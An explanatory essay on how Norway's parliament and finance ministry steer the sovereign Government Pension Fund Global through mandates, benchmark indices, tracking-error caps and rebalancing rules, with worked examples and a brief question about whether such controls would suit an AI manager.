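# Mandates, benchmarks and risk limits: how parliaments control the managers of sovereign funds, and whether the method would work on an AI manager

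## How a parliament steers a fund it does not manage

A sovereign fund, or sovereign wealth fund, is a pool of shares, bonds and other assets that a state owns and invests for future use. Governments have built such funds from oil and gas revenue, trade surpluses and money set aside for pensions. Norway has one of the largest, the Government Pension Fund Global (GPFG). It takes in the state's petroleum revenue, invests it abroad and pays part of it back into the state budget each year. The Norwegian parliament, the Storting, passed the first law for the fund in 1990, and the first deposit followed in 1996.

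The fund was worth NOK 21,268 billion at the end of 2025, according to the Norwegian Government's English summary of its 2026 report to the Storting. Transfers from the fund were expected to pay for about 27 percent of the 2026 state budget, up from about 24 percent in 2025. The public broadcaster NRK reported in *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) that the fund was worth NOK 22,014 billion on 30 September 2026, after a fall of NOK 670 billion in three months. That fall was larger than all the oil money the government proposes to spend in 2027, which Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) put at NOK 608.4 billion.

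Norway's parliament, the Storting, steers the country's sovereign fund through a mandate, the written instruction that sets a manager's objective, benchmark, limits and reporting duties. A member who dislikes a particular share cannot order its sale. Most of the argument over how to steer such a fund is about what the mandate should contain and who should write it.

### The yardstick and the gap

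The manager's performance is measured against a benchmark index, a rule-based list of securities with a weight for each. The GPFG's benchmark covers several thousand companies and bonds, with 70 percent of the long-term weight in shares and 30 percent in bonds. A passive manager tries to copy the index, while an active manager holds more of some securities and less of others in the hope of beating it. In practice, even passive managers depart from the index a little, because the companies that compile indices keep changing them and copying every change mechanically would raise trading costs.

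Active return is the fund's return minus the return on its benchmark. Tracking error is the standard deviation of active return, roughly the typical distance between one year's gap and the average gap. An invented fund shows how the two work:

| Year | Benchmark return | Fund return | Active return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 9.2% | +1.2 points |
| 2 | −5.0% | −5.8% | −0.8 points |
| 3 | 12.0% | 13.2% | +1.2 points |
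| 4 | 5.0% | 4.2% | −0.8 points |

The average active return is +0.2 percentage points a year. Each year's active return is exactly one point above or below that average, so the tracking error is 1 point. In year 2 the fund lost 5.8 percent, but 5 points of that loss came from the index and are the responsibility of whoever chose it, so the manager answers only for the remaining 0.8. A fund with a low tracking error can still be unsafe, because a manager who copied a share index perfectly would have a tracking error of zero and could still lose a third of the money in a crash.

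Norway's figures for 2025 divide in the same way. The GPFG returned 15.1 percent, a very good year for the owner, but the manager finished 0.28 points behind the benchmark. That gap is worth about NOK 56 billion on a fund of about NOK 20,000 billion. Over the past 20 years, the manager has beaten the benchmark by an average of 0.12 points a year. The mandate limits how far the manager can stray from the benchmark by capping forecast tracking error at 1.25 points. NBIM's *Strategy 25 close out report* describes the manager's approach as staying close to the benchmark while keeping active elements in every investment process.

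### From the Storting to the portfolio manager

The Storting has few direct legal powers over the fund, but they are important. The *Act relating to the Government Pension Fund* (Norwegian Government, 2020, English translation) makes the ministry the fund's manager (section 3) and keeps the investments outside Norway (section 6). Money can leave the fund only as a transfer to the state budget, and only when the Storting passes a resolution (section 7). Section 2 sets the objective as the highest possible return at an acceptable level of risk, but the Act does not quantify that risk or set a benchmark.

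The Ministry of Finance sets both the benchmark and the limits in its mandate to Norges Bank, the central bank, and the Storting endorses the key decisions. The ministry seeks that endorsement mainly through an annual white paper, in which it accounts for results, explains the strategy and proposes changes. The 2026 edition, Finansdepartementet's *Statens pensjonsfond 2026* (2026), explains that the ministry puts significant changes to the Storting before they take effect. The ministry is supposed to spell out how each change would affect expected return and risk.

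One such change, made in 2021, stopped the fund's share benchmark from automatically taking in new countries whenever the index provider, FTSE Russell, added them to its global index. The ministry proposed the change and the Storting agreed. As a result, Saudi Arabia, Romania and Iceland are in the provider's index but not in the fund's benchmark. Parliament settled a general rule about markets and did not discuss individual Saudi companies.

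The Act does not require this sequence. Section 9 obliges the ministry to evaluate the fund's management regularly and report its findings to the Storting, but no section obliges it to have a benchmark approved in advance. Prior endorsement rests on practice and on broad support for that practice among the parties. A parliament that copies the arrangement but lacks this tradition would do well to write the step into law. The Storting can also act on its own initiative, as it did in November 2025 when it asked the government to review the fund's ethical rules.

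The Storting's finance committee holds a hearing after the white paper. In May 2026 the central bank's governor, Ida Wolden Bache, told the committee that Norway must be ready for a substantial fall in the fund's value, and that a quick recovery might not follow (*Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, 2026). She conceded that the property portfolio had done poorly over time and acknowledged criticism of how the bank had handled investments linked to the war in Gaza. She then handed over to Nicolai Tangen, who runs the fund from day to day.

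Besides setting the benchmark, the ministry's mandate defines which kinds of asset the manager may hold and sets requirements for risk management, reporting and responsible investment. It also restrains the ministry itself by requiring Norges Bank to make investment decisions and use its shareholder rights independently of the ministry. The ministry wrote that clause and could in principle rewrite it, but it would have to bring such a significant change before the Storting first.

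At Norges Bank the responsibility falls on the Executive Board, which has nine members for this purpose: the governor, two deputy governors and six outsiders. According to the Ministry of Finance's *Governance framework* (2021), the government appoints the governor and deputies for six years and the outsiders for four, and nobody may serve more than twelve years. The law does not formally require expertise, but the ministry checks every year whether the board as a whole has the skills it needs.

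The board then writes rules of its own for the fund, which is managed by a part of the bank called Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM). NBIM's *Executive Board documents* lists an investment mandate, principles for risk management and pay, and a procedure for approving the markets, instruments and bond issuers the fund may use. The board also chooses NBIM's chief executive. It gave Nicolai Tangen a second five-year term from 1 September 2025, according to European Pensions' *Nicolai Tangen secures second five-year term as NBIM CEO*. A finance minister who wanted someone else in the post would have to work through a board whose members sit for fixed terms.

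Under NBIM's published job description for its chief executive, Tangen handles day-to-day management but must take anything unusual, of major importance or of great public interest to the board. If a decision cannot wait, he may make it alone but must then inform the board in writing as soon as possible. He also reports to the board on how much of each risk limit NBIM has used and on any breach of the ministry's mandate.

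Below him, NBIM's leaders delegate authority through further written mandates, each covering part of the money. Some go to NBIM's own portfolio managers and others to outside firms. NBIM has to monitor the outside firms' results, compliance and organisational changes. An internal policy, NBIM (2008), requires duties at this level to be separated to prevent conflicts of interest, fraud and errors. The rules accumulate at each level, so although the Act fills three pages, a portfolio manager works under the combined detail of every document above.

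### Why politicians keep their distance, and why they keep some control

The ministry's first reason for keeping its distance is that choosing a company to invest in, or deciding how to vote at its annual meeting, requires close knowledge of the company and its market. Neither a ministry nor a parliamentary committee has that knowledge for thousands of companies.

The fund's designers worried more about patronage. A former governor of Norway's central bank told an Irish parliamentary committee of the fear that the fund would become a "budget number two", paying for projects that had failed to win a place in the ordinary budget. Companies and other special interests would also want a share. Several of the fund's basic rules address this fear. The fund invests abroad, so no Norwegian firm can lobby for an investment from it. Its transfers to the budget are not earmarked, so every project has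 to compete with every other.

Foreign policy is another reason for ministers not to pick the companies the fund invests in. The fund owns shares across much of the world, and slightly more than half of its benchmark is American. If ministers made the choices, other governments could read each purchase or sale as an act of the Norwegian state and retaliate. In the 2026 white paper, Finansdepartementet describes a growing risk that others will see the fund this way regardless, and argues that Norway must present it clearly as a financial investor at arm's length from politics. That argument is credible only to the extent that the distance is real. The fund's legitimacy at home also depends on that distance, because people need some assurance that the money is not serving whichever party holds office.

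These reasons for delegating do not extend to the largest decision, which is how much risk to take. An expert can estimate how much extra return a higher share of equities is likely to bring and how much deeper the falls will be, but not how large a fall a country ought to be willing to accept. Norway's answer has changed over time. The former governor told the Irish committee that the fund's equity share was set at 40 percent from 1998, 60 percent from 2007 and 70 percent from 2017, each time with parliament's backing. The benchmark also accounts for nearly all the variation in the fund's return, so a parliament that delegated the choice of benchmark would have delegated almost everything.

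A strategy heavy in shares pays off only if the owner keeps them through crashes, and an owner who never really agreed to the risk is more likely to sell at the bottom. The ministry therefore treats endorsement by the Storting as a precondition for holding on in bad years. It is harder to know whether members understand the risk they endorse. The parties agree easily while the fund is growing, so a vote in a good year is weak evidence of how they would behave after a loss of several trillion kroner.

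### The principal-agent problem

Each link in this chain connects what economists call a principal, who owns something or holds authority over it, with an agent, who acts on the principal's behalf. The difficulty is that the agent usually knows more about the work than the principal and may want something different. A fund manager may want a bigger bonus, a larger staff, freedom to try interesting strategies or a quiet life. Some of these wishes lead managers to take too much risk and others too little, as when a manager receives a budget for active management but copies the index.

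The owner cannot solve this by looking at results alone. The invented fund has an average active return of +0.2 points and a tracking error of 1 point. If each year's luck is independent of the last, the uncertainty in an average over *n* years is the tracking error divided by the square root of *n*. After four years that is 0.5 points, so a manager with no skill would quite often average 0.2 or better. It would take 100 years for the uncertainty to fall to 0.1 points, which would put the 0.2 average two such margins above zero. Parliaments cannot wait that long, so owners also rely on limits, reports and inspections, from which they can learn something about the manager's conduct sooner than they could from results.

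A benchmark eases the problem because it gives the owner a comparison that does not depend on the manager's own account. But the manager often helps design the benchmark, and has an obvious temptation to shape it in its own favour. Norges Bank advises the ministry on both the benchmark and the limits, since few others understand them as well. In 2026 the ministry left the limit on departures from the index unchanged, and one reason it gave was that it agreed with Norges Bank that the limit allowed enough room. The decision shows how closely the ministry relies on the bank's judgement, but it is only weak evidence of capture, since the bank was not asking for more freedom and the ministry had also commissioned a review from two academics at the Norwegian School of Economics.

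This helps explain several clauses in the chief executive's job description. NBIM must keep the people who prepare advice for the ministry independent of anyone whose performance the advice could affect. The chief executive needs the board's consent to appoint or dismiss the chief compliance officer, who checks that NBIM follows its rules. If the ministry asks for access to data and analysis systems, the chief executive must ensure that NBIM's contracts with suppliers allow the ministry direct access. The first requirement is probably the weakest, because the advisers and the investors can still report to the same boss.

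The fund's managers already use artificial intelligence, and Bache told the Storting's committee that it had improved decisions and lowered trading costs. The people who use it still draw salaries, can lose their jobs and have to answer questions at hearings. If an AI system became the manager, which of the controls parliaments now use would still work, and which depend on the manager being human?

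## Deciding which choices parliament should keep

Financial advisers usually tell the owner of a large fund to keep control of the strategic asset allocation, the long-term split between broad classes such as shares and bonds. The owner can then leave security selection, the choice of individual shares and bonds, to the manager. People most often support this advice by citing a 1986 study of American company pension plans, which many of them misread.

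### What the pension studies measured

Brinson, Hood and Beebower (1986), in *Determinants of Portfolio Performance*, followed 91 large US corporate pension plans over the 40 quarters from 1974 to 1983. For each plan they calculated a policy return, the return it would have earned by holding its normal proportions of shares, bonds and cash in index form, without trying to time the market or pick securities. They had no record of the plans' official target weights, so they used each plan's average holdings over the ten years as its normal proportions.

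They then ran a regression of each plan's actual quarterly returns on its policy returns. The R-squared, which is the proportion of the variation in actual returns that a straight-line relationship with policy returns accounts for, averaged 93.6 percent and ranged from 75.5 to 98.6 percent. When a plan had a good or bad quarter, its asset mix alone would usually have produced one too. Active decisions lowered the average plan's return by 1.10 percentage points a year, mostly through badly timed moves between shares, bonds and cash.

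Most of the difference in returns between the plans in the study must have come from something other than the split between shares, bonds and cash. The companies had chosen such similar mixes that every plan's policy return fell between 9.47 and 10.57 percent a year, yet actual returns ran from 5.85 to 13.40 percent. Many readers misread the 93.6 percent as meaning that asset mix accounts for nearly all the difference between a good fund and a poor one.

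Ibbotson and Kaplan (2000), in *Does Asset Allocation Policy Explain 40, 90, or 100 Percent of Performance?*, cleared up the confusion by asking three separate questions about 94 American mutual funds that held both shares and bonds, and about 58 pension funds.

| Question | Mutual funds | Pension funds |
|---|---|---|
| How much of a typical fund's ups and downs over time does its asset mix account for? (median) | 88% | 91% |
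| How much of the difference in return between funds does asset mix account for? | 40% | 35% |
| How large is the policy return as a percentage of the fund's actual return? (average) | 104% | 99% |

A figure above 100 percent in the last row means the average fund earned less than its asset mix would have if invested in market indexes. The 40 percent in the middle row depends heavily on how active the managers are. It rose to 81 percent when Ibbotson and Kaplan recalculated it as if the mutual funds had been half as active, and fell to 14 percent when they assumed one and a half times the activity.

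They also found that a fund's particular mix mattered less to its ups and downs than the top row suggests. Replacing each mutual fund's own mix with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lowered the average R-squared only from 81 to 75 percent. Most of the movement came from the whole market rising or falling, which affected every fund.

Xiong, Ibbotson and colleagues (2010), in *The Equal Importance of Asset Allocation and Active Management*, used ten years of data on more than 5,600 mutual funds and removed that common movement by subtracting the average return of all funds of the same type. Among funds holding both shares and bonds, asset mix accounted for 36 percent of the remaining variation and active management for 39 percent. For someone choosing between similar funds, active management therefore matters about as much as asset mix.

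### The question a legislature is asking

A parliament, by contrast, owns one fund and has to decide how much of the market's movement to accept, so it is voting on the common movement that Xiong and colleagues subtracted. They warn against using the low figures from comparisons between funds to decide how much market exposure to take. The results relevant to a legislature are those on variation over time and on the level of return, and the asset mix dominates both.

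In 1991, Hensel, Ezra and Ilkiw raised a fair objection to relying on the variation over time. The method treats holding only cash as the alternative to the chosen mix, and few pension plans would consider that. The objection is weaker for a new sovereign fund. Norway's had no shares until 1998, so leaving them out was a real option. But once a fund holds shares, a parliament is more likely to be choosing between 60 and 70 percent in shares. An R-squared above 90 percent at both levels doesn't help with that choice, so it is better to calculate the difference directly.

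The following figures are illustrative assumptions, not forecasts. Suppose the volatility of shares, meaning the standard deviation of their yearly returns, is 15 percent and that of bonds is 6 percent. Suppose also that the correlation between them is 0.2, on a scale where 1 means they move in lockstep and 0 means their movements are unrelated. With 70 percent in shares and 30 percent in bonds, the fund's variance, the square of its volatility, is:

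(0.7 × 15)² + (0.3 × 6)² + 2 × 0.2 × (0.7 × 15) × (0.3 × 6) = 121.05

The square root is 11.0 percent. The manager might then depart from the benchmark with a tracking error of 0.43 percentage points, about a third of the Norwegian cap. If these departures are uncorrelated with the benchmark's return, they add 0.43², or 0.18, to the variance, about 0.15 percent of the total.

| Shares / bonds | Tracking error | Fund volatility |
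|---|---|---|
| 40 / 60 | 0 | 7.59% |
| 60 / 40 | 0 | 9.77% |
| 70 / 30 | 0 | 11.00% |
| 70 / 30 | 0.43 points | 11.01% |
| 70 / 30 | 1.25 points (the full cap) | 11.07% |

On a fund of NOK 21,268 billion, going from 60 to 70 percent in shares adds about NOK 260 billion to a one-standard-deviation swing in the fund's value, while the manager's departures from the benchmark add about NOK 2 billion. The owner still has good reason to watch those departures, because a gap of 0.43 percentage points between the fund's return and the benchmark's is worth about NOK 91 billion. The gap hardly affects the fund's overall risk because it is as likely to reduce the loss in a bad year as to increase it.

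That conclusion holds only if the manager's departures from the benchmark are unrelated to the market. A manager who prefers riskier shares will tend to lose against the benchmark when the benchmark is falling. With a correlation of 0.5 between active return and benchmark return, the same tracking error would add about 4 percent to the variance. The conclusion also depends on the cap, because with a tracking error of 5 points, uncorrelated with the benchmark, the manager's choices would account for about 17 percent of the fund's variance. An owner who fixes the asset mix therefore controls most of the outcome only if the mandate also limits how far the manager can depart from it.

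### Why 97 percent and 99 percent are different claims

Norwegian governments have used two figures to argue that political decisions built the fund. In its 2026 white paper, the Norwegian Government attributes about 97 percent of the fund's value to contributed capital and the return on the benchmark. The Ministry of Finance's 2025 white paper, citing a 2022 review by Bauer, Christiansen and Døskeland, attributes more than 99 percent of the historical fluctuations in the fund's return to the benchmark.

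The 97 percent refers to where the fund's money came from, and it includes the petroleum revenue that the state paid in, which no investment decision earned. The remaining 3 percent, a little over NOK 600 billion, is roughly what NBIM's management has added before costs. The 99 percent is an R-squared, like Brinson's 93.6 percent, and concerns only fluctuations in returns.

If a manager beat the benchmark by exactly half a percentage point every year, the benchmark would account for 100 percent of the fluctuations in the fund's returns. Yet after 20 years the fund would be about 10 percent larger than if it had only matched the benchmark.

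Norway's early results show a milder version of this. The Storting finance committee's 2007 report, *Innstilling fra finanskomiteen om forvaltningen av Statens pensjonsfond i 2006*, repeated the ministry's estimate that strategy had determined 90 to 95 percent of the fund's return, which left 5 to 10 percent to the manager. Yet the fund's tracking error since 1998 had been only 0.38 percentage points. With the illustrative volatilities above and 40 percent in shares, that would account for about a quarter of one percent of the variance in returns.

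The 97 percent figure helps members of parliament see who is responsible for the fund's size, and the 99 percent figure helps them see what would cause the next large loss. Neither is evidence that 70 percent in shares was the right choice. With 50 percent in shares, the benchmark would still account for over 99 percent of the illustrative fund's fluctuations.

### How Norway went from 40 to 70 percent

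Jens Stoltenberg's government proposed raising the Norwegian fund's equity share from the 40 percent set in 1998 to 60 percent. The Ministry of Finance's *Report No. 24 to the Storting (2006-2007)* (2007), dated 13 April, set out the proposal, with advice from Norges Bank and a strategy council attached. The Storting considered the proposal in plenary on 12 June, and the increase went ahead.

The experts disagreed much more about the next increase. A commission chaired by Knut Anton Mork reported in 2016. Its members included academics, financial experts and two former finance ministers. Every member except Mork recommended an equity share of 70 percent, while he wanted to go down to 50. Norges Bank's *The equity share in the benchmark index for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2016), a letter of 1 December, recommended 75.

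Stortinget's *Innstilling fra finanskomiteen om Forvaltningen av Statens pensjonsfond i 2016*, the finance committee's report on the proposal, sets out the competing reasons. Mork thought the state budget needed steady and predictable withdrawals. The majority thought the country could bear more risk than in 2007, partly because support for the strategy had survived the financial crisis. Norges Bank argued that more of the petroleum wealth was in diversified investments and less in the ground, that shares and bonds had become less likely to fall together, and that the extra return expected from shares had risen slightly.

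The government chose an equity share of 70 percent. It did not give decisive weight to the bank's arguments about extra return or about shares and bonds moving together. It was also cutting its estimate of the fund's expected real return from 4 to 3 percent, but it did not accept lower expected returns as a reason to take more risk by holding more shares. The finance minister, Siv Jensen, said in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Investment strategy decisions for the GFPG* (2017) that a higher equity share required broad political consensus. The Storting dealt with the proposal on 6 June 2017. The following week, the ministry wrote to Norges Bank in *Stortingets behandling av meldingen om forvaltningen av Statens pensjonsfond i 2016* (2017) that the committee's report showed broad support for the strategy.

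The 2017 decision is the better argument for keeping the choice in parliament. Competent people used much the same evidence and recommended equity shares from 50 to 75 percent, which would give the illustrative fund a volatility of 8.6 to 11.6 percent. They disagreed about some forecasts, but mostly about how much uncertainty the state budget could tolerate, which is a political judgement.

The government played down the stakes, arguing that a change of 10 percentage points in the equity share has only a limited effect on the fund's swings, which are large mainly because the fund is large. This is partly right. Adding 10 points to the equity share raises the illustrative volatility by about an eighth, whereas the fund's growth from NOK 1,784 billion at the end of 2006 to NOK 21,268 billion at the end of 2025 made a given percentage loss about twelve times as large in kroner. A parliament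 that votes on the equity share without also deciding how spending should respond to a fall in the fund's value has dealt with only part of the risk.

### A test for what to keep

Brinson and colleagues divide portfolio design into four steps: choosing the asset classes, setting their normal weights, departing from those weights to time the market, and selecting securities. They count the first two steps as policy, and these are a reasonable first list of choices for a parliament to keep. The list doesn't settle every case, but the Norwegian experience suggests a more general test. Parliament should keep a choice if it has a large effect on the fund's risk, if it can stay unchanged for years, and if a member without financial training can understand what it might cost.

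Parliament should keep a choice only if its effect is large, because parliamentary attention is scarce. In 2025 the Norwegian Ministry of Finance decided to remove small companies in emerging markets from the benchmark. This cut the number of companies by about 22 percent but affected less than 1 percent of the benchmark's market value. The ministry can make a change like that and report it to parliament afterwards.

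A choice must also stay sound for years, because parliaments are slow and debate in public. Six months passed between Norges Bank's letter and the Storting's debate, and the 70 percent weight took effect only on 1 May 2019, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Benchmark index*. A judgement that shares are cheap one spring would be useless by the time such a change took effect, and other investors could have traded ahead of the fund.

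Members of parliament need to understand the choice they endorse because their support has to last through a market crash. The possible loss from holding 70 percent of the fund in shares is fairly easy to work out. If shares fall by 40 percent and bonds hold their value, the fund falls by 28 percent. A member who has seen that loss in kroner before the vote will find it harder to claim afterwards that nobody warned them.

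Some decisions pass only part of the test, and it often helps to separate setting a rule from applying it. The fund's mix drifts as prices move, and the rules require a return towards 70 percent shares when the deviation reaches 2 points. At the end of 2025 shares made up 72.2 percent of the actual benchmark. Parliament can approve such a rule, but it should not vote on each rebalancing, because members would have to agree to buy shares during a crash.

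It is harder to decide who should set the tracking-error cap. A low cap has little effect on total risk, and few members could explain what 1.25 percentage points means. But a much looser cap would let the manager control a large part of the risk that parliament thought it had fixed. It would be sensible for the ministry to set the number, explain it as a possible loss in kroner, and bring any substantial increase back to parliament.

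The test covers only financial risk. The Storting also endorses the framework for responsible investment, and a parliament may want to decide which companies it is unwilling to profit from, even when that decision has a negligible effect on risk.

Choices that stand for years still need review, preferably on a date not chosen in response to the market. In January 2026 the ministry's expert council recommended a systematic review of the investment strategy every five years. The Norwegian Government has asked the council to begin a review, with particular attention to the fund's bonds.

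## Building and maintaining the benchmark index

After a vote for 70 percent shares and 30 percent bonds, someone still has to decide which shares and bonds belong in the benchmark index, what weight each one gets, who keeps the list up to date, and what happens when prices push the mix away from 70/30. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Mandat for forvaltningen av Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2010), which the ministry amended in November 2025, sets out Norway's answers in a few pages.

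### Asset classes and countries

The GPFG's index contains only listed shares and tradable bonds, which have regular market prices. The manager may also invest up to 7 percent of the fund in unlisted property and up to 2 percent in unlisted renewable-energy infrastructure. If those assets do better or worse than the index, the difference counts as active return, and the manager is accountable for it.

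For shares, the ministry starts from the FTSE Global All Cap, an index of large, medium and small companies compiled by FTSE Russell. According to Norges Bank Investment Management, the fund's version held 7,397 companies in 44 countries at the end of 2025. The bond index uses lists from Bloomberg and held 19,193 bonds from 2,543 issuers. It is reset every month to 70% government bonds and 30% corporate bonds.

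The share index includes emerging markets such as China, India and Brazil, but the ministry removed emerging-market government bonds from the bond index in 2019, partly because changes in those governments' creditworthiness had been harder to deal with. The bond index includes corporate bonds only if they are in one of seven currencies, which excludes bonds in Japanese yen.

### Why market weights are the usual starting point

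Most indices weight each company by its market value, usually counting only the shares that outsiders can buy (the free float). Suppose an index has two companies, A worth 60 billion and B worth 40 billion, and a fund owns 1 percent of each. If A's share price rises by half, A makes up 90 billion of the index's 130 billion, or 69 percent. The fund's holding in A is now worth 0.9 billion of its 1.3 billion, also 69 percent, so the fund doesn't need to trade. It needs to trade only when companies enter or leave the index, issue shares or buy them back.

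An equally weighted fund would have started with 0.5 billion in each company. After the same price rise it would hold 0.75 billion of A and 0.5 billion of B, and would have to move 0.125 billion from A to B to make them equal again. Equal weights stop a few giant companies from dominating the index, but the fund has to trade constantly to maintain them.

A very large fund also could not invest the same amount in every company. If the GPFG divided its equity investments equally among 7,397 companies, it would hold about NOK 2.1 billion of shares in each. The mandate generally limits the fund to 10 percent of the votes in any one company, so it could not hold that much in a company worth less than about NOK 21 billion.

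Factor weights favour shares with a trait associated with higher returns in the past, such as a low price relative to profits. Somebody has to choose the traits, the fund has to trade as companies gain and lose them, and the owner has to accept long periods when they don't bring higher returns. Norway uses factors but keeps them out of the index. Under its mandate, the manager must aim for an active return that draws on several such sources of risk, so if the factors do poorly, the manager's results suffer rather than the benchmark's.

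Under market weights, the fund holds the most of whatever investors currently price most highly, so any pricing error carries over into the index. The problem is more obvious with bonds, because the governments and companies that borrow most get the most weight.

### Regional factors, GDP weights and climate tilts

Norway departs from market weights in both parts of its index. For shares, it multiplies each country's market value by a regional factor and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. The factor is 2.5 for developed European markets, 1 for the United States and Canada, and 1.5 for everywhere else. NOK 100 billion of freely traded German shares therefore gets the same weight as NOK 250 billion of American ones.

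The lower North American share makes the fund less dependent on one country, which is how the ministry defended it in 2020. It also reduces the fund's return whenever American shares do best, as they have in recent years. The size of the factors is a matter of judgement, and there is no theoretical reason for Europe's to be 2.5 rather than 2.

Factors cost less to run than fixed regional shares because a region's weight moves with its prices, so the fund doesn't have to trade to keep the weight constant. Folketrygdfondet, which manages Norway's smaller domestic fund, asked for such floating weights, but Finansdepartementet declined in its 2026 white paper to introduce them.

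For government bonds, the mandate weights countries by the size of their economies (GDP) and not by the size of their debts. Each December, a country's GDP weight divided by its market weight gives an adjustment factor for the next 12 months. The GDP figure is a weighted average over three years, taken from data that the International Monetary Fund publishes each October. In a letter of 31 August, Norges Bank's *The Government Pension Fund Global* (2026), the bank compared GDP weights with market weights and with a Bloomberg index that scores countries on debt, budget deficit and trade balance:

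| Government bonds, June 2026 | Market weights | GDP weights | Fiscal-strength weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 43.4% | 48.1% | 28.7% |
| Euro area | 28.5% | 26.9% | 40.1% |
| Japan | 15.9% | 7.0% | 15.1% |
| United Kingdom | 6.9% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| Other developed markets | 5.2% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

Japan's adjustment factor on these figures is 7.0 divided by 15.9, or 0.44. Weighting by GDP more than halves the money lent to Japan, which has a very large debt, but it also increases the money lent to the United States, which scores badly on fiscal strength, so GDP is at best a rough guide to whether a government can pay its debts.

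From 2001 to 2025, a GDP-weighted bond index returned 142 percent in dollars, against 126 percent for a market-weighted one, or roughly 0.3 percentage points more a year. Norges Bank attributes the difference largely to holding less Japanese debt while the yen was falling, which may not happen again. It also calls GDP weighting the largest source of complexity and operational risk in the index. AP4, one of Sweden's state pension funds, also uses a GDP-weighted global bond index.

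A climate-tilted index gives less weight to companies with high emissions, or more to those that are cutting them. AP2, another of the Swedish funds, uses a version of Bloomberg's corporate bond index with climate adjustments. Putting the tilt in the index makes the owner responsible for its cost, whereas a manager that tilted the portfolio on its own initiative would have to defend the result as active management. But the owner has to trust somebody's emissions data and method, and outsiders find a tailor-made index harder to check. Norway has no such tilt, but it requires the manager to stress-test the portfolio against a scenario with 1.5 degrees of global warming.

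### What the index provider decides

The mandate names the FTSE Global All Cap, and so adopts FTSE Russell's rulebook and most later changes to it. FTSE Russell decides which companies are large enough to include, which country each belongs to, how much of its stock counts as free float, and whether a market is developed or emerging. Even the political ban on oil producers relies on an industry code that FTSE Russell maintains.

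In 2021 Norway's finance ministry decided to shorten the list of companies in the index by covering only 96 percent of the market's value, expecting about 6,600 to remain. In August 2023, FTSE Russell added more Chinese companies after a trading link with Hong Kong opened them to foreign investors. The same 96 percent rule then gave an index of about 7,300 companies, according to Norges Bank's *Government Pension Fund Global* (2025).

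The financial effect was small, and the index's overall exposure to small companies fell. The bank warned that lowering the coverage to 95 percent would restore the expected number of companies only temporarily, since markets and the provider would keep changing. It suggested that the ministry instead consider dropping small companies in emerging markets, which would leave about 5,700 companies. That would slightly reduce the weight of emerging markets unless their regional factor were raised from 1.5 to 1.65. A parliament that wants a particular outcome, such as a certain weight for a region, should state it in the mandate and not assume that a rule will keep producing it.

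Norway has protected itself against some of the provider's decisions. Its block on new countries in the share index covers every market added since the start of 2019, and a similar rule gives a weight of zero to countries and currencies added to the government bond index since 31 January 2023. But the mandate does not fix which countries count as developed and which as emerging. If FTSE Russell promoted a European country already in the index to developed status, the country's factor would rise from 1.5 to 2.5, and a weight of 0.3 percent would become about 0.5 percent without anyone in Norway making a decision.

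Other owners make exceptions one at a time. Japan's Government Pension Investment Fund follows an FTSE index of world government bonds but leaves out China. It did so because Chinese bonds do not settle through the usual international systems, the market was too illiquid for a fund of its size, and foreigners could not trade the futures.

Very large new listings could soon matter more than any of these cases. Norges Bank's letter of 1 September, *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026), includes future listings of OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Databricks in its projection of the world share market. Suppose a company worth 1,000 billion dollars sells a tenth of its shares to the public. Under free-float weighting, the index counts it as worth 100 billion. If its founders and early investors later release another 40 percent of the shares, it counts as 500 billion,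 and every fund that follows the index has to buy more. The index provider's rules on entry dates and free float determine when the funds buy. A ministry could reasonably ask its manager to report every rule change by the provider that moves more than a stated amount of money.

### Drift, and the trigger that ends it

The mandate defines two versions of the index. The strategic index is always 70 percent shares and 30 percent bonds. The actual index starts at that split and drifts as prices move. The ministry measures the manager's return and risk against the actual index. If it used the strategic index, the manager would have to trade constantly to stay at 70/30, or its results would differ from the index for reasons that had nothing to do with its choices.

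Under the ministry's rule, rebalancing begins if the share of equities in the actual index is more than two percentage points away from 70 percent on the last trading day of a month. If the index starts at 70/30 and bond prices don't change, shares have to rise by about 10 percent to reach the upper limit or fall by about 9 percent to reach the lower one. In 2017 the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Management mandate for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2010) still allowed a deviation of four points, so from the same starting point shares could have fallen by about 17 percent before the fund had to buy.

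At the end of 2025, equities made up 72.20 percent of the actual index, just past the trigger. The first two rows use that figure and the fund's value on the same date, and the last two show the position after a hypothetical 20 percent fall in share prices.

| NOK billion | Shares | Bonds | Total | Equity share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 15,355 | 5,913 | 21,268 | 72.2% |
| After a return to 70 percent | 14,888 | 6,380 | 21,268 | 70.0% |
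| After shares fall by 20 percent | 11,910 | 6,380 | 18,290 | 65.1% |
| After a second return to 70 percent | 12,803 | 5,487 | 18,290 | 70.0% |

In the first step, the index moves NOK 468 billion from shares to bonds. In the third row, the fund has lost nearly NOK 3,000 billion, and the rule requires it to sell bonds to buy NOK 893 billion of shares.

The real process is slower than the table shows, because the index returns to 70 percent gradually. The ministry keeps the exact steps secret, presumably so that other investors can't trade ahead of the fund. Transfers into or out of the fund don't move the index toward 70 percent, because the mandate requires them to leave the mix of the actual index unchanged.

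If a parliament sets the equity share but has no rebalancing rule, drift can add more risk to the fund than the manager is allowed to add. With the illustrative volatilities used earlier for shares and bonds, drift from 70 to 72.2 percent equities raises the fund's volatility from 11.00 to 11.28 percent. Using the manager's entire tracking-error allowance raised it only to 11.07 percent.

Some owners keep some discretion over rebalancing. Norges Bank rebalances its staff pension fund when the asset mix passes set thresholds, but only if it judges that the fund can bear the risk. This condition makes sense for a pension scheme that could run short of money after a crash. But an owner that might panic could use the same condition as an excuse to stop buying at the worst time.

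### The 2026 review

The ministry's Expert Council, a panel of three economists, reported in January 2026. It wanted the fund to remain spread across many countries and called for a full review of the bond index. It also thought Norway's way of governing the fund might take too little account of concentration in particular industries. The ministry then asked Norges Bank about both subjects, and the bank answered in the letters of 31 August and 1 September.

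Norges Bank recommended cutting the government share of the bond index from 70 to 50 percent and replacing GDP weights with market weights. It would also add more bonds from public agencies and local authorities, as well as American mortgage bonds guaranteed by federal housing agencies. It argued that GDP weights no longer clearly spread the risk better, because high public debt, which once set Japan and a few euro countries apart, is now common across rich economies. This is a fair argument against GDP weights but a weaker one for market weights, which would raise Japanese government debt from 4.6 to 7.4 percent of the index.

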